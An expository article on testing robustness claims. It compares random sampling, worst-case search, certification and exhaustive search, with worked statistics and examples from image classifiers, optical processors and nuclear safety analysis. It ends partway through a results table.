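# Random sampling and exhaustive search in tests of robustness

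## What a robustness claim says

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep working when its inputs, its data or its internal parts change within stated limits. An image classifier is robust to blur if it still recognises a tumour in a slightly unfocused scan. An optical processor is robust to misalignment if it still computes the right answer when a lens is a fraction of a pixel out of position. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), a guide for evaluators at the US Department of Defense, also calls for performance to decline gradually as the changes grow.

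To check a claim of robustness, a tester deliberately changes the system or its input and records whether the system still works. Each change is called a perturbation. In most of the literature, testers perturb inputs, for instance by adding a little noise to every pixel of a photograph. They can also alter the training data, the weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) or a physical component. A perturbation that leaves the input alone is called an intervention.

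A claim's perturbation set contains all the perturbations the claim covers. For images, the usual set contains every pattern of noise that changes no pixel by more than a fixed amount, called the radius. A common radius is 8/255 of the full brightness range. Such sets are far too large to list. Mu and Lim (2025) note in *Get Global Guarantees* that a single small image of a handwritten digit can have over 10<sup>200</sup> neighbours.

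A robustness claim needs to state the set of inputs it covers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) use the term "threat model" for the wider specification of what an attacker wants, knows and may change. They argue that without a threat model, a robustness claim is often either impossible or trivial to refute. It is trivial to refute when the attacker has no limits, because the attacker can then replace the picture with a different one.

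### Failure rate and worst-case error

Suppose a classifier $f$ receives an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$, and the tester adds a perturbation $\delta$, drawn at random from a distribution $P$ over the perturbation set. The failure rate at $x$ is the probability that the answer comes out wrong:

$$p(x) = \Pr_{\delta \sim P}\left[\,f(x+\delta) \neq y\,\right]$$

The worst-case error makes no use of $P$. Write $S$ for the perturbation set and $e(x,\delta)$ for the error that the system makes on $x$ under $\delta$. Then

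$$E^{*}(x) = \max_{\delta \in S} e(x,\delta)$$

The error may be graded, like the percentage by which a predicted pressure is off, or it may be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. In the second case, if even one member of $S$ gets a wrong label, the worst-case error is 1, however rarely a random draw would pick that member.

A failure rate under random noise means little unless the tester names the noise distribution. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 image models, tested an undefended ResNet-18 (a small standard network) on CIFAR-10 (a collection of tiny colour photographs). At a radius of 0.12, the network kept its correct answer on 47.07% of draws with uniform noise and 30.6% with Gaussian noise, which correspond to failure rates of 53% and 69%.

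A single experiment can show both that large errors are rare and that the worst error is larger than random sampling finds. In *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) simulated an optical processor with 32 alignment and hardware settings, each of which could lie anywhere within a tolerance. For each of 120 models, they drew 1,000 random devices and also searched for bad ones, with the random part of the fabrication errors held fixed. The device found by the search had 1.06 to 2.71 times the error of the worst random device. Because no random device was as bad as the one found by the search, at most 0.37% of devices are that bad, at 95% confidence for each model. The random draws give little information about how large the error can get.

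### Three claims in similar words

"The model is robust to noise" can mean at least three things. The average claim is that the model gives mostly right answers over many inputs and many random perturbations. The rate claim is that the failure rate on each input, or on a stated share of inputs, is no higher than, say, 1%. The worst-case claim is that no member of the perturbation set makes the model fail.

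The ResNet-18 in *PRBench* shows how much accuracy under random noise can differ from accuracy under attack. Zhang and colleagues tested each image with 100 random draws of uniform noise of at most 8/255 per pixel. The network classified 97.64% of draws correctly, averaged over images, and on 89.82% of images it got at most one draw wrong. Its accuracy was 0.0% against the stronger attacks, which search for a damaging noise pattern for each image separately. The random-noise figures count only images that the network classified correctly without noise, while the attack figure counts the whole test set, but accuracy under attack would be zero on either set of images.

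The average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed across images. Overall, 2.36% of draws failed. The 90% of images that met the 1% ceiling contributed at most 0.9 percentage points of that, so the remaining tenth must have failed on at least 14% of their draws. A user whose images resemble that tenth would see a much higher failure rate than the average.

Researchers disagree about which claim a tester should make. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents robustness to most perturbations, rather than all, as a middle way between average-case training, which gives accurate but brittle models, and worst-case training, which gives robust but overly conservative ones. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that likelihood matters more in a clinic, where the trouble comes from defocused cameras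 and ageing equipment. Their results support this. A network with 90.68% accuracy on clean tissue images kept its correct answer only 40.20% of the time under motion blur, with no attacker involved.

The argument for testing with an adversary is that random trials can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that fails once in a billion trials with one that never fails. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of telling them apart, whereas an adversary trying to cause the failure may find it. If a strong adversary can't make a system fail, that is also evidence that unforeseen accidents won't.

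Much of this disagreement depends on where the perturbations will come from once the system is in use. If they come from sensor noise, the failure rate is the right number, provided that the tester's distribution resembles the real one. If they come from a person looking for a failing case, the failure rate mostly measures how long that person would take to find one by blind guessing. Brown and colleagues recommend reporting both average and worst-case performance, even where deliberate manipulation is unlikely.

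Mu and Lim point out that rate claims have their own difficulties. Someone has to justify the ceiling on the failure rate. A finite sample also cannot establish that the true rate is below that ceiling, so the tester must add a confidence level. The result is a probability about a probability, which makes the claim harder to read but still useful.

### The worst perturbation for each input, or one for all

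A worst-case claim over many inputs is still ambiguous. The tester may look for the worst perturbation of each input separately, or for one perturbation that does the most damage when it applies to every input alike. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, define a risk for each case and prove that they stand in a fixed order:

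$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[e(x,\delta)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} e(x,\delta)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over inputs. The left side applies a single $\delta$ to every input, while the right side allows a different $\delta$ for each. The inequality holds because an attacker who chooses a perturbation for each input can choose the same one every time, and so can do at least as much damage as an attacker limited to a single perturbation.

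The gap can be wide. Suppose there are ten images and ten perturbations, and each image fails under exactly one perturbation, a different one for each image. An attacker who can choose a perturbation for each image breaks all ten, an error of 100%, while applying any single perturbation to all ten images breaks only one, an error of 10%.

The physical situation usually determines whether the per-input or the shared-perturbation claim applies. A semi-transparent sticker on a camera lens, an attack that Mummadi and colleagues discuss, adds the same pattern to every picture. A misaligned lens in an optical processor likewise affects every input, so Roy and colleagues score each device by its mean error over many inputs. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, consider the per-input claim overly conservative where an attacker cannot compute a fresh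 perturbation in real time. Training for it can also reduce accuracy. When they trained networks for the weaker, shared-perturbation claim instead, accuracy on clean images was up to 10.3% higher than with standard certified training. Claiming robustness to per-input attacks after testing only shared perturbations is a worse error, because the test did not include per-input attacks.

### One failure, or none

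One valid failure refutes a worst-case claim, but a search can establish the claim only if it covers the whole set and finds no failure.

Claims about averages and rates already allow for some failures. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a model has 90% accuracy under attack at a radius of 4/255. One more misclassified image does not contradict that claim, but a single misclassified image inside a region certified as safe contradicts the certificate.

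An annual contest for neural-network verifiers, programs that try to prove properties of networks, follows the same logic. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a program earns 10 points for a correct proof that the property holds or for a correct counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When two programs disagree, the burden of proof falls on the one that reports a violation, since anyone can run and check a counterexample.

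A test may find no failures even when a few perturbations cause large errors. Suppose the perturbation set has exactly 1,000 members, of which 998 leave the system's error at 3% or less and two push it to 40%. The tester counts any error above 10% as a failure. The worst-case error is 40%, and if every member is equally likely, the failure rate is 0.2%. The average claim and a rate claim with a ceiling of 1% are therefore true, but the worst-case claim is false.

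Now the tester draws 100 of the 1,000 at random, without replacement. One failing perturbation is among the 900 untested ones with probability 900/1000. Given that, the other is among the remaining 899 with probability 899/999. The chance of missing both is therefore

$$\frac{900}{1000} \times \frac{899}{999} \approx 0.81$$

About four times in five, the test finds neither of the two cases with larger errors, and the largest error it records is 3%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them, the tester would have to run 777 of the 1,000 cases.

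There are four ways to go about such a test:

- A random test draws perturbations from a stated distribution and estimates the failure rate.
- An exhaustive search runs every member of the set, here all 1,000, and so settles all three claims, but it needs a finite set and enough computing time.
- A guided search uses earlier results, or gradients (which show how small changes to the input raise the error), to choose the next perturbation, and it may reach the bad pair in a few dozen steps or never.
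- A proof reasons about the whole set at once and, if it succeeds, yields a certificate: a guarantee that no member causes an error above a stated bound.

### Bounds from below and from above

The largest error that a search has found is the searched error. The worst-case error cannot be smaller than an error that has actually occurred, so the searched error bounds it from below. A certificate bounds it from above:

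$$\text{searched error} \;\le\; \text{worst-case error} \;\le\; \text{certified bound}$$

*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) offered its certificates for just this reason: attacks supply only the lower bound, and exact computation is intractable.

The gap between the attack result and the verified result varies widely from one network to another. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a "student" network on CIFAR-10 with the help of a "teacher" network trained to resist attacks. At a radius of 2/255, a strong standard attack failed to break the student on 68.39% of the test images, and a verifier proved it safe on 65.08%. The share of images on which the student withstands every perturbation in the set therefore lies between those figures, with 3.31 percentage points undecided. The teacher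 did better against the attack, at 72.41%, but the verifier could not prove it safe on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds, and Melis and colleagues put its certified accuracy at about zero. The teacher may well be the more robust network, but nobody has shown that it is.

The bounds reverse when the figure is accuracy instead of error, which causes confusion. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true worst-case accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. Brown and colleagues describe performance under optimised perturbations as "a lower bound or worst-case robustness". That holds only if the optimiser has found the true worst case; otherwise, the figure overstates the model's robustness.

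### Two opposite mistakes

A system can look resistant because the search was weak. The clean test of 100 perturbations is a toy example, but Roy and colleagues found the same problem in simulated heat-exchanger models. In 11 of the models, none of 1,000 random devices pushed the error in mean pressure above 1%, but the device found by the search did. This has been a serious problem in published work. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues wrote that other researchers quickly showed most papers proposing defences to be incorrect, and they suspected that this was in large part because defences are hard to evaluate.

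A system can also look vulnerable when it is not, because the failures are not real or the claim does not cover them. In the toy example, the tester might report a perturbation that is not among the 1,000. Or the judge, the person, rule or model that decides whether an output is a failure, might mark a correct output as wrong. Carlini and colleagues describe a defence that is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size by one measure of distance. An attack that exceeds that limit, or that keeps to a limit on a different measure, may reveal something useful about the system, but it does not disprove the claim.

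A tiny numerical difference can decide whether an input lies inside the perturbation set. Earlier editions of the verification contest accepted counterexamples that exceeded the specified limits by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this in effect enlarged the perturbation set, so one program could prove a property, another could refute it, and the rules could count both as correct. In 2026 the organisers checked every submitted input against the original limits, with no tolerance.

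## What random samples can and cannot show

To run a random test, the tester chooses a distribution of perturbations, for example uniform noise within the radius, and decides how large an error counts as a failure and how many draws to make. The tester then runs the system on each draw and counts the failures. If $k$ of $n$ draws fail, the estimated failure rate is $k/n$, and a confidence bound indicates how far the true rate could plausibly be from that estimate.

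The bounds assume independent draws from one distribution and a single test, so they do not hold if a tester repeats the test until it passes. Suppose a tester finds a failure, adjusts the system, and tries again with 100 fresh draws, repeating this until a batch has no failures. If the true failure rate is 1% and the adjustments do nothing, a single batch has a 37% chance of showing no failures, but there is a 90% chance that at least one of five batches will show none.

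### Zero failures in n draws

If the failure rate is $p$, all $n$ draws succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is well known in medicine, where *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof of safety. A hundred clean draws are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, and a thousand with a rate of up to 0.3%. The clean test of 100 perturbations in the toy example therefore doesn't support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, although the claim is true. Supporting it would take 299 clean, independent draws.

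The usual textbook interval, $k/n \pm 1.96\sqrt{(k/n)(1-k/n)/n}$, is useless here, because it shrinks to a width of zero when $k=0$. The Clopper-Pearson interval works for any count. Its upper end is the rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which $k$ or more would:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j} = 0.025$$

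For 0 failures in 1,000 draws, the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is $1-0.025^{1/1000}$, or 0.37%, the figure given for the optical processors. It is higher than the 0.30% from the rule of three because the two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side. For 3 failures in 1,000, the interval runs from 0.06% to 0.87%.

Testing many systems also weakens the bound. Each of 120 intervals can be wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong may be much higher than 5%. Roy and colleagues divide the 5% by 120 to get a bound that holds for all 120 of their models at once. This gives a one-sided limit of 0.78%.

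### The largest of N errors

A tester without a failure threshold can instead record the largest error in $N$ random draws, which is a worst-of-k test with $k=N$. This test gives a guarantee about a quantile of the errors, but not about their maximum.

Let $q$ be the error that a random draw exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$, and suppose for simplicity that the errors have a continuous distribution. All $N$ draws fall below $q$ with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Otherwise the largest of them is at least $q$, and a further draw would exceed it with probability at most $\varepsilon$. To keep the chance of a bad sample below $\delta$, the tester needs $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \delta$, that is

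$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\left(1/(1-\varepsilon)\right)}$$

Chen and Zhou (2008), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, credit this bound to two groups of control engineers who derived it independently. They prove that it also holds when the distribution has jumps, in which case the tester may need fewer draws.

| Share of draws allowed above the largest error ($\varepsilon$) | Confidence ($1-\delta$) | Draws needed |
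|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 1% | 99% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 6,905 |
| 1 in a million | 95% | about 3 million |

Raising the confidence takes few extra draws, because $N$ grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. Covering rarer cases takes many more, because $N$ grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. $N$ does not depend on the number of dimensions, so 59 draws are enough whether a system has two uncertain settings or two million. This is the great attraction of sampling, but it is possible only because the guarantee ignores the rarest $\varepsilon$ of cases.

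Estimating a failure rate to a fixed precision takes more draws than bounding a quantile. By the Chernoff bound, $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ draws are enough to estimate a probability to within $\pm\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, or 18,445 draws for one percentage point at 95% confidence. *Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-RoMulOC* (2016) describes a control-engineering toolbox that offers both calculations. The toolbox calls the largest-of-$N$ calculation "worst-case performance estimation", which is misleading because the result can be far below the worst case.

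### The 59 runs of nuclear safety analysis

The first row of the table is an industrial standard. To license a reactor, analysts simulate accidents such as a loss of coolant, with the uncertain inputs drawn at random, and compare a quantity such as the peak temperature with a legal limit. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced a formula by the statistician Samuel Wilks to the field in the early 1990s. The largest of 59 runs, which analysts call a 95/95 limit, exceeds the 95th percentile with probability $1-0.95^{59}$, or 95.2%.

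Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, object that the limit is not repeatable. If a second analyst makes another 59 runs, the new maximum is higher than the old one half the time. To show how much this matters, they replaced the reactor code with random numbers from a skewed (lognormal) distribution and took the largest of 59 a thousand times. The maxima ranged from 22 to 132, while the true 95th percentile of that distribution is about 28.

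The guarantee held up in the simulation, where 940 of the 1,000 maxima were above the 95th percentile, close to the predicted 952. But the spread of the maxima shows that the largest of 59 runs is a poor estimate of any particular quantity. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, also object that the maximum tends to lie well above the 95th percentile, which makes the results overly conservative. In Pál and Makai's example, the typical maximum is about 38, a third higher than the 95th percentile.

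More runs help with both problems, because the tester no longer has to use the maximum. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to sort the results and take the lowest one that is still at or above the chosen percentile with the chosen confidence. With 93 runs, this is the second-largest result. With 1,000, it is the 39th largest, which usually lies close to the 96th percentile.

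Pál and Makai prefer to count the runs that stay within the legal limit and put a binomial bound on the success rate, much as in the Clopper-Pearson calculation. By their method, 99 successes in 100 runs are enough for a 95/95 claim. Counting also extends easily to several outputs, since a run can be called a success only if every output stays within its limit. Wilks' formula has to change in that case, as *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* points out.

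Neither method rules out rare violations. Pál and Makai propose a test problem in which 1% of the possible states break the limit. An analyst who made 59 runs would miss every violation 55% of the time. Passing the device would still be correct under a 95/95 standard, which allows a failure rate of up to 5%.

### Designs tuned on random samples

So far, the system was fixed before the draws began. But engineers often use the random draws to choose the design, which makes those draws seem unreliable as a test of it. The scenario approach, a method from control theory, gives a guarantee even in this case.

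An engineer wants the design $x$ that minimizes an objective while meeting a constraint $f(x,\theta)\le 0$ for every possible value of an uncertain parameter $\theta$, which usually means infinitely many constraints. The scenario approach draws $N$ values of $\theta$, called scenarios, and finds the best design that meets the constraint for those $N$. In predictive control, for example, a scenario can be one random sequence of disturbances over the planning period. The chosen design may still violate the constraint for other values of $\theta$, and its violation probability, $V(x)$, is the probability that it does so for a newly drawn $\theta$. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) illustrates the risk with a design that satisfies all five of its sampled constraints and violates 20% of the rest.

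The guarantee depends on how few scenarios actually determine the design. If removing a scenario would allow a cheaper design, it is a support constraint. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) explains that a convex problem with $d$ adjustable numbers has at most $d$ of them. The remaining scenarios had no influence on the result, so they serve much like a fresh test set. The resulting bound is

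$$\Pr\left[V(x^*_N) > \varepsilon\right] \le \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}$$

where $x^*_N$ is the chosen design. With $d=1$, the right side is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$ and the answer is again 59 runs for a 95/95 guarantee. This is no coincidence: finding the lowest ceiling that covers every sampled error is a scenario problem with one adjustable number, and its solution is the largest error. Two adjustable numbers need 93 scenarios, and ten need 311.

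The main restriction is that the constraints must be convex. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) presents the lack of any other requirement on them as an advantage of the method. More recent work, including *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026), extends the guarantees to designs that must meet several criteria, separately or all together. But the bound above does not help with training a neural network on random perturbations. The training problem is not convex, and with millions of weights in place of $d$, the bound would require millions of scenarios. The simple remedy is to finish training first and then test the fixed network on new draws.

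### Severity and the choice of distribution

All these bounds limit how often failures happen, but not how bad they are. Two systems might both pass 1,000 random draws with errors of 3% or less, and so have the same bounds, even if the unseen failures are errors of 11% in one and meaningless output in the other. An engineer needs other information about how much damage a failure could do before accepting a failure rate of 0.3%.

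The bounds also hold only for the distribution that the tester sampled from, although they are often called "distribution-free". *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) uses that term to mean that the scenario bound is valid whatever the distribution is, Gaussian or not. Future perturbations must still come from the same distribution as the sampled ones.

A tester who samples from the wrong distribution can still bound the failure rate in use if they know how much more likely failing perturbations could be in use than in the test. For example, if no failing perturbation is more than ten times as likely in use, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test, so a bound of 0.3% becomes 3%. Without such a limit, a test with no failures does not bound the failure rate in use. In the toy example, the two failing perturbations could be the two that a particular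 factory produces every day.

Often there is no true distribution for the samples to match. Pál and Makai note that reactor analysts choose their distributions by engineering judgement. Chen and Zhou point out that a tester can randomise an uncertain parameter to explore its possible values, even if the parameter itself is not random. For example, a lens already glued in place has one fixed, unknown misalignment. If the tester draws misalignments uniformly, the failure rate describes the test procedure more than the lens.

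### Why random draws miss harmful directions

With many settings, random draws tend to cancel out. A simple model makes the effect exact. Let the error be a base value plus a contribution from each of $d$ knobs:

$$e(z) = e_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} g_j z_j, \qquad z_j \text{ independent and uniform on } [-1,1]$$

The slope $g_j$ is the change in error from turning knob $j$ from its centre to one end. The error is largest when every knob is at its harmful end, where it exceeds $e_0$ by $\sum_j |g_j|$. A uniform variable on $[-1,1]$ has variance 1/3, so the variance of the error is $\sum_j g_j^2/3$.

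If all the slopes equal $g$, the worst excess is $dg$ while the standard deviation is only $g\sqrt{d/3}$. The worst case therefore lies $\sqrt{3d}$ standard deviations above the mean: 9.8 for 32 knobs and 54.8 for 1,000 knobs. The random errors are close to Gaussian, and the largest of 1,000 Gaussian draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. So the worst of 1,000 random draws reaches

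$$\frac{3.24}{9.8} \approx 33\% \text{ of the worst excess at } d=32, \qquad \frac{3.24}{54.8} \approx 6\% \text{ at } d=1{,}000$$

Roy and colleagues use this model as a rough guide to their optical processors. They approximate the largest Gaussian draw by $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is too high at this sample size and so gives 38% at $d=32$.

Increasing the number of draws from a thousand to a million raises the 33% only to about half and the 6% to about 9%, because a large error needs most of the knobs to be off in the harmful direction at once. The chance that all 32 even fall on the harmful side of centre is one in 4.3 billion. But a tester who knows that the model is additive needs just 33 runs to find the worst setting. One run has every knob at its centre, and each of the others tests one knob to learn the sign of its slope.

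A tester can't work out the gap between the largest sampled error and the worst case from the number of knobs alone, because the gap depends on how many of them affect the error. If a single knob causes nearly all the error, the largest of 1,000 random draws gets to within about 0.2% of the worst excess, even with 999 harmless knobs beside it. Real systems are also not additive, and interactions between knobs can make the gap larger or smaller than an additive model predicts.

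### The distance to a classifier's boundary

For one kind of classifier, the failure rate under random noise determines the worst case exactly. A linear classifier separates two labels with a flat boundary. Let the nearest point of the boundary be at distance $r$ from an image $x$, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. The label changes if it exceeds $r$. With $\Phi$ for the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution, the failure rate is

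$$p = \Phi(-r/\sigma), \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works through the case of noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ and a failure rate of 1%. The decision boundary is then 0.23 away, regardless of the number of pixels. The length of the noise does depend on that number, and is typically $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pixel values. This gives 0.17 for three values and 5.54 for the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. So the classifier withstands 99% of random changes of size 5.54 but fails under a well-aimed change of 0.23, which is 24 times smaller.

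Lowering the failure rate moves the boundary surprisingly little. The distance to it is 0.48 at one failure in a million and 0.60 at one in a billion. A system whose random failures are too rare for any practical test to detect can still be only two or three times harder to attack than one that fails on 1% of draws.

The formula can also be used to bound the worst case from random samples. If 1,000 random draws produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%, which for a linear classifier means the boundary is at least 0.27 away. This bound holds only because the tester knows the shape of the boundary.

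Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the linear formula fits them. They tested several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). For each image, they measured the noise level at which 1% of random draws cause an error, then used a gradient-guided search to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the nearest error found was close to the formula's prediction. The network trained to resist attacks deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

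One example shows how the prediction can fail. The network labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", and the formula predicted that the nearest error would be at a distance of 0.246. A search for a chosen wrong label found an error at 0.189, reasonably close to the prediction. A search that allowed any wrong label found one at 0.024, which the network labeled "indri", a kind of lemur. The failure rate for one wrong label did not reveal this other error region, at about a tenth of the predicted distance.

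If a fraction $p$ of noisy copies fail, with $p$ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ of an error. This theorem holds for classifiers of any shape, and a flat boundary is the best case because it puts errors as far away as the theorem allows. Failures under noise therefore prove that small damaging changes exist for typical noisy images. Observing no failures doesn't prove that such changes are absent, because a thin region of errors can come very close to an image while taking up almost none of the space around it.

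### Estimating rare failures

When failures are too rare to count, a tester can sample more often where they are likely and correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. The tester draws from a distribution $Q$ that favours failures and weights each one by how much less likely it was under the original distribution $P$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\delta_i \text{ causes a failure}]\;\frac{P(\delta_i)}{Q(\delta_i)}, \qquad \delta_i \sim Q$$

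$P$ and $Q$ are probability densities, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average if $Q$ can produce every failure that $P$ can.

Centring the noise nearer to the failures can greatly reduce the number of draws needed to estimate a rare failure rate. If a linear classifier fails on one draw in a million, its boundary lies 4.75 standard deviations from the input. Estimating that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 million ordinary draws. If the tester centres the noise on the nearest point of the boundary, half of the draws fail, and about 540 are enough for the same precision.

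However, the tester has to know where the failures are. Suppose there is a second boundary at the same distance on the opposite side. The true failure rate is then two in a million, but the shifted draws practically never reach the other side. The tester gets an estimate of one in a million with a small standard error and cannot detect the mistake from the data. Using a mixture of several shifted distributions, or adding some ordinary draws, gives some protection.

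Extrapolation is the other approach. Extreme-value theory predicts that, for many distributions, the amounts $y$ by which errors exceed a high threshold $u$ follow a standard form, the generalised Pareto distribution:

$$\Pr(e > u + y \mid e > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{s}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The tester fits a curve with scale $s$ and shape $\xi$ to the largest observed errors and uses it to estimate the probability of larger errors. If $\xi$ is negative, the curve ends at $u + s/|\xi|$, which looks like an estimate of the worst case.

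A curve fitted to the largest errors in a random sample can badly underestimate the largest possible error. Roy and colleagues fitted such curves to the largest 1% of errors among 100,000 random devices. The fits predicted the largest observed error to within about 6%, but in two of the four tasks the curve implied a maximum possible error smaller than one a search had already found. The maximum was 21.6% in one task, where the search had reached 26.2%, and 2.06% in the other, where the search had reached 2.54%.

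Extrapolation works as long as the unseen errors continue the pattern of the observed ones. In the additive model with 32 knobs, random errors rarely exceed 5 standard deviations, while the worst case is 9.8, and the data contain very little information about errors between those values. Extrapolation fails completely if the worst errors come from a separate mechanism that no random draw has triggered. It is reasonable to use a fitted tail to estimate a failure rate somewhat below those already measured, but not to locate the worst case.

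### What only sampling can answer

A search for the worst case cannot show how common failures are. A damaging perturbation that a search finds might occur in one device out of ten or one in a billion, and someone who has to set a warranty or choose between two suppliers needs to know which. Random sampling can estimate this rate. If a factory's variations really are uniform within tolerance and the failure rate is at most 0.37%, the factory should expect no more than 37 bad devices in 10,000.

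Sampling also has practical advantages. Chen and Zhou note that many worst-case problems in control are computationally intractable, and that the bounds engineers compute instead can be very conservative. Random testing needs no gradients and no knowledge of the system's structure, so it is useful even for checking defences against attackers. Ford and colleagues found that accuracy under random noise can separate defences that help from those that only leave gradient-guided searches without a usable gradient.

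When a system behaves randomly, a tester needs repeated draws to know whether a perturbation had any effect. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single different answer to an altered prompt is weak evidence of an effect. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, sample a set of answers to the original prompt and another to the altered one. They measure how similar in meaning the original answers are to each other and to the new ones, and compare the two sets of similarities. Then they shuffle the answers between the groups many times and count how often shuffling produces as large a difference. If it rarely does, the perturbation has shifted the model's answers. Otherwise, the test has detected no shift in meaning, though the answers may still differ in ways the similarity measure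 doesn't capture.

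## Testing every perturbation in a finite set

A tester may be able to run every perturbation in a finite set. To estimate how long this would take, the tester multiplies the number of perturbations by the number of inputs and the time one evaluation takes, and also by the number of repeats if the system behaves randomly. The table below assumes 1,000 inputs and 1,000 evaluations a second.

| Perturbation set | Members | Evaluations | Time |
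|---|---|---|---|
| Orders of four answer options | 24 | 24,000 | 24 seconds |
| Grid of image shifts and rotations | 775 | 775,000 | 13 minutes |
| Orders of ten answer options | 3,628,800 | 3.6 billion | 42 days |
| Corners of a 32-knob box | 4,294,967,296 | 4.3 trillion | 136 years |

A corner of the box is a setting with every knob at one end of its range, so the box has $2^{32}$ corners. Language models are slower than the table assumes, but even at one second per answer, the test in the first row takes less than seven hours.

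For a deterministic system, an exhaustive search leaves no statistical uncertainty about the inputs it covers. The tester can also weight the recorded results to calculate the failure rate under any distribution over the set.

A tester who only needs to know whether a model withstands every perturbation can stop at the first failure. Zong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, tried the possible orders of the answer options in multiple-choice questions and moved on to the next question as soon as the model gave a wrong answer. Stopping early leaves the failure rate unknown.

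The tester can also keep the number of runs manageable by using fewer inputs. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, has 133 perturbed settings: 42 kinds of image corruption at three strengths each, plus seven changes that are either on or off. It runs every setting on a 20% sample of each dataset. Its worst-case figure is the largest drop in average accuracy from any one setting, so it supports a shared-perturbation claim, not a per-input one.

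Testing fewer inputs is usually safer than testing fewer perturbations. A random sample of inputs gives an estimate with a known margin of error, but a sample of perturbations can miss the worst case by an unknown amount.

### A grid of shifts and rotations

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, compared exhaustive search with tests that needed less computation, using the same networks. They rotated images by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. Their grid had 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 combinations. A network was counted as correct on an image only if it gave the right label at every grid point.

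The tests that required less computation were a single random perturbation, a worst-of-10 test and a gradient search. The gradient search started from a random shift and rotation and took 200 steps in the direction that most increased the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is.

The table shows the accuracy of four of their networks, in percent. The pixel-robust network trained on attacks that slightly alter pixel values. The augmented network trained on randomly shifted and rotated images, which is called data augmentation.

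| Test | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, pixel-robust | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 92.6 | 80.2 | 76.0 | 66.0 |
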